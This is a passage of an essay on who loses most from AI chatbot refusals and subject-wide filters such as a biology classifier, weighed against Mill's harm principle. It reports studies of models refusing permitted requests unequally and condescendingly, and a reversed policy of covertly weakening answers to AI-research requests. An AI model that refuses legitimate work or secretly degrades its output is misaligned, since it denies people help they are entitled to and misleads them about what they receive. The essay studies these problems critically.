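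The objection about false precision is the most serious, because more money would not solve it. In *Test–Retest Reliability of Capability Measurement in the UK General Population*, Al-Janabi, Flynn and colleagues (2014) gave people the ICECAP-A capability questionnaire twice, two weeks apart. Their answers were only moderately consistent, and somewhat less so than answers about health. A small change in a capability score may therefore not reflect a real change in someone's capabilities.

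Combining the answers into an index requires further assumptions. The Glasgow researchers gave each of their 18 questions the same weight and reported an average capability of 12.44. Equal weights make self-respect count as much as adequate shelter, and the researchers call this approach simplistic. The developers of ICECAP-A derived weights by asking people which levels of each capability they considered best and worst. These weights are less arbitrary, but they describe people in general and may not fit the person who was refused. London and Heidari's warning against automating their model applies here too, because a computer-generated score can look more objective than the judgements behind it.

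Researchers can reduce the problem by separately reporting hours, money and the number of people below each threshold. If they also want a single ranking of policies, they should show whether it changes under other reasonable weights and measures. Which ban is worse for the care worker depends partly on how likely she is to leave her job. A developer that saw only the compromise scores of 96 and 66 would not know that this matters.

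## Who loses most

The same restriction can limit some users' freedom far more than others', for two reasons. One is unequal refusal, where the system refuses some people more often than others who make the same request. The other is unequal alternatives, where the system refuses everyone equally but some people have worse ways to get what they wanted.

Unequal treatment and unequal loss can each occur without the other. Suppose two nurses share an office with a drug handbook on the shelf. A chatbot tells one of them the maximum dose of a drug but refuses to tell the other, who writes less fluent English. The second nurse finds the dose in the handbook within a minute. The chatbot has treated her worse than her colleague, but she has lost almost nothing.

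When OpenAI restricted how its model described faces in 2023, blind people had fewer alternatives than sighted people. Be My AI used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe photographs to people who are blind or have low vision. Be My Eyes, the company behind it, said in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) that the model might blur faces or leave out descriptions of them for privacy reasons. A sighted person who met the same restriction could look at the photograph, while a blind person had to ask somebody else or do without.

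### Refusals that depend on who is asking

The clearest early evidence of unequal refusal comes from models that developers have long since replaced. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave three models 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. They put a short biography of the supposed user before each question, varying the person's education, English proficiency and country of origin.

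Of Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B, only Claude refused more questions when a biography described the user as a less educated, non-native speaker of English. It refused nearly 11% of questions with that biography and 3.61% without one. The rates were 0.03% and 0.19% for GPT-4, and 1.83% and 1.95% for Llama 3.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues judged 43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users condescending, patronising or mocking. In one refusal, Claude wrote that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". When the less educated user came from Iran or Russia, Claude also declined questions on subjects including nuclear power and women's health, although it answered them correctly for other users. These were quiz questions, so little was lost, but a woman who gets the same treatment when she asks about her own health could lose a great deal.

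Some newer models still refuse certain simulated users more often than others, though not always the ones we might expect. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs et al., 2026) put political survey questions from 2,700 simulated users to several models. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 25.5% of the questions from conservatives, 16.2% from liberals and 11.9% from people with no stated leaning. It also refused White users more often than users of any other race. GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4% of questions overall, and no user characteristic changed its rate by more than 5 percentage points.

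These questions asked the model to rate its agreement with political statements. Claude Haiku 5.5 declined to answer 72% of the questions about abortion, but a user who doesn't learn a chatbot's opinion on the subject has probably lost little. The difference between conservatives and liberals is harder to defend, because both groups asked the same questions.

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found a racial gap in the opposite direction. In their prompts, a sales executive introduced himself as Black, White or Singaporean and asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to complete sentences from Wikipedia. The model was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse him when he said he was Black than when he said he was White. Haq and Saldías also tested Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B, which never refused.

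Nearly all of Gemma's refusals (1,705 of 1,743) were evasions, such as requests for the full prompt when the user had already sent it. A second message might have solved the problem. Black users would still have reason to object if the model made them repeat themselves more often because they are Black, even if each repetition took only seconds.

Haq and Saldías also wrote some of the instructions in African American or Singaporean English, without a biography. Evasions fell sharply, which they call a "dialect jailbreak", but leaving out the biography seems to explain most of the fall. Gemma evaded 630 requests when the user said he was Black, 116 in African American English without a biography, and 95 in standard English without one.

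Real users may not behave like these simulated ones. They seldom begin a question by stating their race and job, and they can rephrase it or explain what they meant. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the results. But chatbots that store earlier conversations may have details of a user's background even if she doesn't repeat them. The experiments show that personal details can change whether a model refuses, but they did not measure how often this happens to real people.

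### Refusals that depend on whom a request is about

A model may also refuse because a request mentions a particular group, regardless of who sent it. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 open-weight models questions such as whether a Muslim or a Black person would call a given text offensive. The models had no information about who was asking.

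The choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task and then the group mentioned. Llama 2 13B refused 87.4% of the questions about offensiveness, while Qwen2.5-32B refused none. Newer Llama and Qwen models generally refused less than older ones, but Gemma 2 refused more than its predecessor. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues suggest that earlier research overestimated the effect of personas, though the effect was still large for some models. For example, Gemma 2 9B refused 13.2% of the offensiveness questions that mentioned a group and almost none of those that didn't.

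In other experiments, researchers tell the model to play a person. According to *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer a survey about abortion for 61.2% of the characters who had not finished high school, but for only 4.2% of those with some college education. The low education belonged to the character and not to the person asking, so this gap does not show discrimination against less educated users. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, also assigned characters to models and found very different refusal rates for descriptions that meant the same thing. Such refusals may depend more on the wording of the description than on the group it describes.

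When the request itself is harmful, unequal refusal disadvantages some of the people targeted rather than the user. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models to write abusive texts about 41 groups. The models refused more often when the target was Mexicans, Jews or transgender people than when it was Americans, Taoists or men. Someone who wants help insulting Taoists has no good claim to it, so a refusal would not wrong him, but the lower refusal rate leaves Taoists less protected.

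Language can matter both as a feature of the user and because it changes the words in the request. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Njuguna and Feng, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 4,900 unfinished sentences about social groups, such as "A [group] is known for...", each in English and in Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English sentences and none of the Swahili ones. Gemini refused none in either language. Of GPT-5.2's refusals, 104 concerned race or ethnicity, and it refused 17.8% of the English sentences about a "Black person".

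Swahili speakers were not necessarily better served. A stereotype appeared in 39.2% of GPT-5.2's English completions about race and 51.2% of its Swahili ones. The machine translations contained errors, so unnatural Swahili may explain some of the difference between languages.

On medical questions, the pattern was reversed for one older model, GPT-4o. *HealMed* (2026) reports that it refused 1.5% of questions in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu, but none in English. If the questions were spread evenly over the nine languages, that is only six refusals in Swahili and eight in Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of all the questions. Neither study supports a general claim that chatbots refuse Swahili speakers more often, or less.

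A rule about content can affect some users more than others, because people often ask about themselves and their families. *VISTA* (2026) tested how six models respond to pictures of people. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of the time when the person was Asian and 35.4% when the person was Black, while four of the other models almost never refused. An Asian user who relied on Qwen2-VL to describe her family photos might get more refusals than a Black user doing the same, although the model had no information about either user.

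### People with fewer alternatives

What a person can do after a refusal depends on her conversion factors, of which disability is the best documented. The American Foundation for the Blind's *The AI Quagmire* (2026), which surveyed 1,070 American AI users with disabilities, notes that AI may be especially helpful for turning pictures or audio into text. For someone who can't see the picture or hear the recording, a refusal may remove the only immediate way to get that information.

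*Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT* (2025) describes interviews with 21 blind or low-vision people in the United States. One woman wanted to post a photograph, but the AI described it only as showing "two people" and didn't identify which friend was on the left. Another used AI to understand her mammogram report. Her alternatives were to book another appointment or ask her sister to consult her brother-in-law. If the AI had refused, she could still have found out what the report said, but only by waiting or giving up her privacy.

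The answers could also be wrong. One participant's AI tool repeatedly described her pregnancy test as positive, then as negative. Losing such a tool may matter less than it seems, at least for tasks it does badly.

David Redmond, a Be My AI user, recalls that the tool described images with faces one week and blocked all of them the next. He accepted that the privacy concerns had some basis, since the tool had once given him a person's name without his asking. *Cripping AI* (2026) adds that safeguards may withhold information about risks in private spaces that a sighted person might notice at a glance.

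People with money can get around some of these restrictions. Several of the blind participants used Aira, a service whose human agents work under confidentiality agreements, but one pointed out that its free calls are limited. Help from Be My Eyes volunteers is free, but some participants would not show them a tax form or a rent statement. Few participants could afford smart glasses. A blind person with little money may therefore have to either show her finances to a stranger or leave the document unread.

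The language people read affects how many other sources they can turn to after an AI refusal. Zhang and colleagues report that Common Crawl, a vast public collection of web pages, is about 42.6% English and 0.01% Swahili, although more than 100 million people speak Swahili. Someone who reads only Swahili probably has fewer places to look up a medicine. These percentages are only a rough guide to how much Swahili speakers lose from a refusal, because many also read English and others can ask a nurse or a relative.

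How far people live from a professional matters most when the chatbot tells them to see one. A man with a clinic on his street may lose an hour by following that advice. A farm worker far from a clinic might lose a day's wages and the bus fare, and the kidney patient who gave up her Saturdays would lose even more if her clinic were further away. Researchers do not seem to have measured how much distance adds to what people lose from a refusal, so the size of this effect is a guess.

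Digital skill helps people get an answer despite a refusal. In Haq and Saldías's experiment, Gemma completed some versions of each of 706 prompts and evaded others. An experienced user might delete her biography and try again, whereas a beginner might take the evasion as final. Knowing about other tools also helps. Some of the blind participants listed five they used, while others listed only one.

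These disadvantages often come together. A blind farm worker with little money and no clinic nearby can't easily use one resource to make up for the lack of another, for example by paying for a taxi to a doctor. Surveys that report the effects of disability, income and distance separately could understate her loss.

### Whether equal refusal rates are fair

A developer might argue that its policy is fair if it refuses every group at the same rate, because it controls its refusals but not people's wages or the location of clinics. Comparing refusal rates is also a good way to detect discrimination, provided everyone asks the same questions.

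But people refused equally often can lose very different amounts, as with the law student and the tenant who both asked about evictions. To compare the effects of unequal refusal rates and unequal losses per refusal, suppose a chatbot refuses 36 of every 1,000 questions from office workers and 110 of every 1,000 from farm workers. After a refusal, office workers need 10 minutes on average to find another answer, and farm workers need an hour. The refusal rates are roughly Claude 3 Opus's for anonymous users and for less educated, non-native speakers, but the times are invented.

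| Policy | Hours lost by office workers | Hours lost by farm workers |
|---|---|---|
| Current rates (36 and 110 refusals) | 6 | 110 |
| Both groups at the lower rate (36) | 6 | 36 |
| Both groups at the higher rate (110) | 18 | 110 |

Lowering the farm workers' refusal rate to 36 removes most of the gap, so unequal refusal is well worth correcting. Even after that change, farm workers still lose six times as much as office workers. The developer could also make the rates equal by refusing office workers more often, but that would help nobody.

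Equal overall refusal rates are not enough to make a chatbot fair, and fairness does not always require them. Security researchers ask for attack code more often than poets do, so a chatbot that applied the same rule to every request would probably refuse a larger share of the researchers' requests. This difference would not show that the chatbot was biased against them.

Sen's objection to measuring advantage by resources also applies to refusal rates, because groups that are refused equally often may differ in what they can do without the chatbot's answers. The proposed trial of refusal policies would allow a fairer comparison if researchers reported results separately for each group.

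### The privacy objection

The developer may reply that it can't take people's alternatives into account without collecting personal data, such as their addresses and incomes. Checking London and Heidari's conditions automatically raised the same problem. The early results for Claude 3 Opus also suggest that a model may use personal details to refuse people more often.

This is a good argument against tailoring refusals to individuals. It is a weaker defence of the existing policy, because a developer can write one policy for everyone with the users it would hurt most in mind. Suppose research with volunteers shows that a chatbot's refusal to read prescription labels is a small nuisance to most people but leaves many blind users without a private way to check their medicines. The developer can then let the chatbot read labels for everyone, without finding out who is blind.

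AI that helps blind people also helps people with bad intentions. This hardly matters for reading prescription labels, but an app that names strangers from photographs could help a stalker. In 2023, Be My Eyes wanted the model to describe faces, but treated identifying people as a separate and harder legal question.

Users could also choose their own settings. *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT* proposes sensitivity profiles that people can adjust, and processing on the user's own device so that private images need not leave it. A blind user might switch on detailed descriptions of people without proving that she is blind. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer would still learn that she had chosen the setting, but this would reveal little about her if sighted people used it too. Since anyone could switch it on, such a setting suits only abilities that do little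 harm if misused. For more dangerous ones, developers may require proof, as they do when they check the identities of professionals.

Even when a chatbot has to refuse, it can offer everyone more than one alternative. If it mentions a free phone line as well as a clinic, a user who can't travel can call instead, without telling the developer anything about herself.

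## When a whole subject is closed

A filter on biology is a domain restriction. It affects a virologist but not a historian, even if both have the same income, skills and AI subscription. Unlike mistaken refusals, domain restrictions are deliberate, and users can predict them because they consistently block the same kinds of question. They also affect everyone who wants to use the AI for that subject, whether their purpose is good or bad.

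Predictability helps users to some extent. A virologist who knows that a model won't discuss viruses can pick another tool before she starts, whereas an erratic filter may stop her halfway through an analysis. But after a single mistaken refusal, a user can often rephrase the question or carry on with the next one, and neither option helps the virologist when the whole subject is closed, because her next question will be about viruses too.

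### How the Fable 5 filter works

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it intentionally blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic explained in August that the model could significantly help someone who wanted to make a biological weapon, and that such a person's requests could look like ordinary research. For example, to make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against.

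The filter is one of the classifiers Anthropic uses to screen requests. The company writes rules about what the filter should catch, then uses them to produce its training examples. Like the cybersecurity filter, it has a safety margin, a range of requests that it blocks even though they are very likely harmless. At launch this margin was wide enough that the false positives, harmless requests that the filter blocks, included patients' questions about their own lab results.

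Anthropic's own apps sent blocked biology requests to Claude Opus 4.8 at launch and later to Opus 5. Anthropic reported in the launch documents that Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 in the areas where its classifiers triggered.

How much users lose through fallback depends on what they are trying to do. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, reports tests by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions. A student revising for an exam would have lost very little. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, Fable 5 scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. That result is closer to the experience of people who used the model through its programming interface (the API) without setting up a fallback, because they got no answer to blocked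 questions.

Users may lose more from fallback on long tasks. In another test in the same article, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled by itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards switched to Opus 4.8. The two groups had different tasks, so the switch may not explain the whole gap.

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a narrower filter. It had rewritten the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the change cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic expected far fewer fallbacks on questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork, and more help for doctors and nurses with clinical tasks. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed closed, and Anthropic said professional biologists and drug developers still could not use Fable 5 for their work.

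We can't tell from the 85% figure how much researchers gained, if anything. Suppose patients and students caused 85 of every 100 fallbacks and researchers caused the other 15. An update that let through every patient and student but no researchers would cut fallbacks by 85%.

### Why Anthropic did not wait

Anthropic could have held Fable 5 back until it had a better filter, but it argues that this would have delayed the model for all users by weeks or months. The broad filter left biologists no worse off than waiting would have, since they could still use the Opus models, and other people got Fable 5 sooner.

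This is a good argument, but it compares only two policies. Anthropic could also have launched with the filter and let some biologists past it from the first day, as it did for a small group of cyberdefenders. It enrolled the first participants in a life sciences programme only in late August, and was setting the programme up with the US government. Outsiders can't easily judge whether Anthropic could have exempted biologists by June.

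The argument also gets weaker with time. It explains why Anthropic launched Fable 5 with biology closed, but not how long the subject should stay closed. The model was available for only about 40 days before the August update because the government ordered its suspension, but the restriction has lasted much longer for virologists.

### A small share of sessions

At launch, Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered a fallback in less than 5% of sessions on average. A low average can still include users who lose access to a whole subject.

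Suppose a model has 1,000 users who each have 50 sessions a month. Twenty of them are biologists, and the filter blocks all their sessions. Only 1,000 of the 50,000 sessions are blocked, or 2%, but the biologists cannot use the model at all. If the same 1,000 blocks were spread evenly across all users, each person would lose one session in 50, and most would hardly notice.

The same thing happened in Vals AI's tests. Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of the questions about biology and cybersecurity. Yet its overall score was 75.14% with fallback and 74.92% when refusals counted as failures, so someone choosing a model by its overall score would have seen almost no difference.

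A developer could show such losses by also reporting the share of users who lose more than half of their sessions. In the invented example, this share would be 2% if the blocks fell on the biologists and zero if they were spread evenly across users.

A restriction on biology may even stop biologists from using the model for work that has nothing to do with biology. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the filters check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A toxicologist asking for help with a travel budget might therefore set off the filter because her earlier conversations were about poisons. This could also explain why the disease modeller set off the filter in coding sessions by typing only "Hello".

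### The restriction since August

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic still advised against using Fable 5 or its successor, Fable 5.1, for professional biology research and drug development. The filters sent a large share of dual-use biology queries to Opus 5.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5.5 also has biology filters, similar to Fable 5's, because it is better at biology than Opus 5. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design fall back to Opus 5. This is consistent with the small test, in which Opus 5.5 refused the saponin question and Opus 5 answered it.

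A virologist without verified access therefore stayed on Opus 5 for her research while a historian could move on to Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. Her access was no worse than a year earlier, but if a rival laboratory has a much better model, she may no longer be able to publish first or win the grant that pays her salary. Sen argued similarly about poverty in his 1983 lecture, saying that having less than other people can leave someone unable to do things she could do if everyone had equally little.

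Anthropic's own researchers did not face the same limits. *Claude accelerates protein design* presents results that Anthropic obtained with its Mythos and Opus models while it was blocking life science research in its most capable model. The difference is not necessarily unfair, because a company can supervise its own staff more closely than outsiders, but an outside protein designer would still have been at a disadvantage.

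### Who can get verified access

Some biologists can get past the filters. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives verified organisations access to its strongest models for their own research and development. OpenAI has a similar biology programme, whose applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply on their organisation's behalf. OpenAI also describes a special access programme for select institutions that have service agreements with it. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers.

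Programmes designed for institutions leave out people who don't belong to one. A retired toxicologist may know as much as her former colleagues, and a father may want to read everything about his child's rare disease. Both can use the weaker model, which may be enough for the father but is less likely to be enough for the toxicologist if she is still doing original work.

The rules for cybersecurity are more detailed. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, there were three levels of access in early December 2026.

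| Level | Work it opens | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing attack tools | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

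Individuals need a paid subscription and a government photo ID, must describe their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, stores the ID and selfie. Anthropic can view them through Persona's system, for example to review an appeal. Organisations also provide their legal name, address and registration number, and confirm that they have certain security measures.

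These terms are somewhat better than the engineer behind techtipsy suggested. The target for Defense Access is two days, and an organisation with an exemption from Anthropic's data retention rules can keep that exemption for internal work. An independent researcher has no such exemption and must let Anthropic retain her conversations.

Red Team Access is harder to get. Freelance penetration testers, whom companies pay to find flaws by attacking their systems, can't apply as individuals, however skilled. A small testing firm may qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. Otherwise it must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two testers with professional certificates, publish information about its services, and supply a recent test report, contract or client reference.

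Anthropic may turn away some organisations for reasons they can't change. Its October rules also list the risk that someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access. A well-run hospital might fail this test because of its country's laws. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police.

It makes sense to ask for more proof before giving access to more dangerous abilities. But several of these requirements measure an applicant's standing as well as her trustworthiness, which puts well-intentioned people without an institution behind them at a disadvantage. Anthropic also warns that its filters may still block some permitted security work even after approval, and the programme leaves the biology filters in place.

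### The hidden limits on AI research

A virologist can see when a fallback has happened, but Fable 5 also launched with limits that users could not see. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes them from the system card, Anthropic's 319-page report on the model and its safeguards. When someone asked for help developing the most advanced language models, for example with designing chips to train them, Anthropic would make the answers less effective without telling the user or switching to another model. Its methods could include rewriting the prompt, steering the model's internal activity and slightly retraining the model.

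Anthropic's reason was that recent models could speed up their own development. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and it wanted to avoid helping the people most willing to break them.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. This is another case where an average hides a concentrated loss. If all organisations sent the same number of requests, and all the affected requests came from those organisations, the limits would have weakened the answers to at least 30% of their requests. AI companies probably send far more requests than most organisations, so the true share may be much lower.

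Hidden limits can do more damage than open refusals. Suppose a researcher asks Fable 5 to implement a new training method, and the model deliberately writes poor code. The method performs badly, so she concludes that the idea was wrong and abandons it. Researchers Anthropic never meant to affect would also have reason to worry, because they couldn't tell a weakened answer from an ordinary mistake.

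Researchers complained loudly, and Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the launch and apologised. "We made the wrong tradeoff," the company told Fortune (2026). In another article, Fortune (2026) reported that users would now see when a flagged request fell back to Opus 4.8, and that API users would get a reason. Visible limits are easier to get around, since a user who sees a block knows when to try different wording. Anthropic also expected more false positives while it refined the filters.

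The critics wanted different things. In a follow-up post, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop limits on AI development altogether. Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, suggested reversing the restriction, so that the laboratory with the best model would stop using it for advanced AI development and everyone else would have access. His proposal highlights a conflict of interest. A limit that slows dangerous research may also slow Anthropic's competitors, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much each consideration influenced the decision.

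### Many options, but on someone else's terms

Anthropic introduced and withdrew the hidden limits by its own decision. Some political philosophers, notably Philip Pettit, think that being subject to another's uncontrolled power of this kind can make people unfree even when nobody uses it against them. They call this domination. The standard example is a slave with a kind master who never interferes. The slave can still do as he likes only as long as the master lets him.

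Can a user with many options be unfree in this sense? Suppose two security researchers can do exactly the same things today, but one relies on verified access to Claude and the other has an equally good open-weight model on her own computer. Their capability sets are identical, so comparing their options would not distinguish them.

Their positions still differ, because Anthropic can take away the first researcher's access. In its approval letter, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (September 2026), Anthropic reserves the right to revoke or narrow that access "if we determine that your activity falls outside the approved use cases". It does not claim a right to withdraw access arbitrarily, but it writes the rules, monitors whether she follows them, and decides whether she has broken them.

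One objection is that every supplier can stop serving a customer, and nobody thinks a baker dominates his customers. But they can easily go to another bakery. Anthropic likewise has little power over the researcher if she can switch to the open-weight model in an afternoon, but it has a great deal of power over her if her job depends on Claude and nothing else is good enough.

In that case, the power could affect her even if Anthropic never used it. She might avoid criticising the company in public, or drop a legitimate project because the company's monitoring system could misclassify it. Under the capability approach, these can count as losses because she would be less free to speak or work than before.

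Suppose instead that she acts just as she would have anyway, and Anthropic never interferes. A defender of the capability approach could say that an option is worth less if someone else might remove it. But the loss would then depend on how likely removal is, and with a reliably kind supplier it would be close to zero. Pettit thinks she is unfree even then, because she depends on the supplier's goodwill. The two views disagree about whether freedom depends only on what people can do, or also on their standing relative to those who could stop them.

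When evaluating AI restrictions, it seems best to record domination separately from the loss of options. Domination is a minor concern for people who use a chatbot to plan holidays and can switch to another in a minute, but a serious one for people who can't do their jobs without a particular model. Even for them, the comparison with slavery is an exaggeration, because they can change jobs and the AI company controls only one part of their lives.

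The law and the risk of losing customers also limit Anthropic's power. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic originally kept everyone's Fable 5 conversations for 30 days. Companies including Microsoft restricted their staff's use of the models, OpenAI announced a way to monitor safety without keeping such data, and Anthropic relaxed its rule less than three months after the launch.

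This kind of control works best for people with influence. Large companies got the retention rule relaxed, and well-known AI researchers got the hidden limits made visible in a day. A freelance tester whose application was rejected has neither a large contract to cancel nor a large audience. Government control does not always help her either, since a government order took Fable 5 away from its users in June.

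### Notice and appeal

A developer can reduce domination without opening the closed subjects if it lets users find out about decisions and challenge them. Notice has improved since the launch of Fable 5, when Claude Code recorded model switches in a separate log and professional testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered. After a switch, Anthropic's apps now show a label naming the model that wrote the answer. Users can also turn off automatic switching, so that a block pauses the conversation and they decide what to do next. But the filters also check files and stored memory, so a user may still not know which text caused the block.

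Users have weaker means of challenging a block. Anthropic invites them to report mistaken blocks and uses the reports to improve its filters. This may help future users, but the person who complained doesn't get a ruling on her own case. An organisation or individual refused cybersecurity access can reapply to the same company after seven days.

Anthropic charges users for some blocked requests, including those that its biology filters stop before the model produces any output. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and it says these filters have some of its lowest false positive rates. A biologist whose harmless question triggers one of these filters is still charged.

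Attackers could use full explanations of every block to learn how to evade the filter. An independent reviewer could prevent this by looking at the details in private and telling the user only the result and the general reason. To keep the number of cases manageable, the reviewer could hear only from people who have lost or been denied verified access, or whose work the filters keep stopping. The reviewer would also need a deadline, since a favourable decision after six months is of little use to someone with a two-month project.

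## Restrictions that protect other people

A review process can correct mistakes in applying a rule, but the rule itself still needs a justification. The justification for the limits on biology and cybersecurity is that a misused model could harm other people.

### The harm principle

The best-known account of when protecting others justifies a restriction comes from the philosopher John Stuart Mill. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that society may use power over an adult against his will only "to prevent harm to others", not to make him healthier or happier. Mill applied this to the pressure of public opinion as well as to the law.

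Mill thought that harm to others justifies interference only in some cases. Someone who does well in a competitive exam may take a place that another candidate badly wanted, and Mill thought society was right to allow this. His harm principle therefore depends on which losses count as harm.

In *Beneficent Intelligence*, the right to pursue a life plan is limited by other people's basic entitlements. The capability approach therefore suggests that society may restrict one person's freedom in order to keep others above their basic thresholds. Poisoning would put a person below those thresholds, but a disappointed candidate normally stays above them. The person whose freedom is restricted has basic thresholds too, so a rule that left patients unable to take their medicines safely would need a much stronger defence than one that spoiled a hobby.

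Mill was writing about compulsion, and a company that withholds an answer does not compel anyone. But he also objected to limits on the sale of poisons because they stop the buyer from getting something, not because they restrict the seller. A user who can't get an answer is in a similar position to the buyer.

### Bearing a limit because of someone else

If a man asks a chatbot how to poison his neighbour, a refusal limits him because of what he intends to do. A virologist working on a vaccine intends no harm, but a filter blocks her request because someone else might send the same one to cause harm. Mill's harm principle seems to protect her, since it lets society deter conduct only if that conduct would harm someone, and hers would not.

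Mill recognised this problem in the case of poisons. If people bought them only to commit murder, the government could ban them. But people also need poisons for useful purposes, and any restriction on murderers affects the other buyers too.

Applying the harm principle to the developer could justify the limit on the virologist. A company that offers dangerous help to anyone who asks puts people at risk, even if nearly all its customers are honest, so society may limit what it supplies. The virologist's loss is a side effect of that limit, and it is just as large whether or not the limit is justified.

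Mill also thought that society could require people to bear a fair share of the common defence. The virologist's loss might count as her contribution, but it hardly seems a fair share, because a historian gets the same protection from a pandemic and gives up nothing. A developer that blocks virology requests therefore seems to owe virologists something in return, such as fast verified access or a lower price. Anthropic instead charges for some of the requests it blocks.

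Mill wanted restrictions to apply to the dangerous person where possible. He opposed limiting the number of pubs because this would inconvenience everybody when only a few drink too much. But he would have let the law penalise someone for getting drunk if they had already been convicted of drunken violence. This approach works only if society can identify the dangerous person in time.

### The argument for closing a subject

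A developer that closes virology to ordinary users can defend the decision with four premises:

1. Someone who misused the model could cause severe harm.
2. The model would give that person real help, beyond what they could get elsewhere.
3. The developer can't reliably tell such people from legitimate users.
4. No milder measure would protect others nearly as well.

The claim about severe harm is strongest for diseases that spread between people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that bird flu has killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections but does not yet spread efficiently from person to person. A version that did could cause a severe pandemic. Anthropic also cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

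The claim is weaker for much of the rest of biology. A toxin can kill the people exposed to it, but it doesn't spread from person to person. A question about a patient's lab results hardly threatens anyone. The danger of a pandemic may justify blocking questions about parts of virology, but it can't by itself justify a filter that also blocks questions about basic cancer mechanisms.

### How much the models help

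Anthropic concluded from its own tests that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning abilities the person could not get elsewhere. It says the model outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks. The announcement includes no figures, so outsiders can't tell how large the uplift would be. However, Anthropic had a commercial reason to conclude the opposite, since the filter made its product much less useful to biologists.

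The best public experiment found that older models gave novices little help with laboratory tasks. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, and the rest to use only the internet.

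The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus not known to cause disease. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

This result does not rule out that the models helped. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the group with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and a larger share of the group reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The researchers combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI was a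 hindrance, to 2.62.

The participants' experience helps explain the modest effect. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, errors that novices would have found hard to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial can't show how much Fable 5 would help, because Anthropic released it nearly ten months after the trial ended. A model that made fewer mistakes with DNA sequences might remove the obstacle that stopped many participants. People have also become more experienced with AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced models could do.

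The trial also studied novices, but Anthropic worries about skilled scientists too. A trained biologist might gain more from the same model because she can spot a bad answer and ask a better question. However, the researchers made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker by supplying a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a novice acting alone would have to obtain.

Anthropic's September report is evidence about what people try to do with AI. The company searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states and found roughly 35 research efforts. It says that most were ordinary civilian science but that some had notable dual-use potential.

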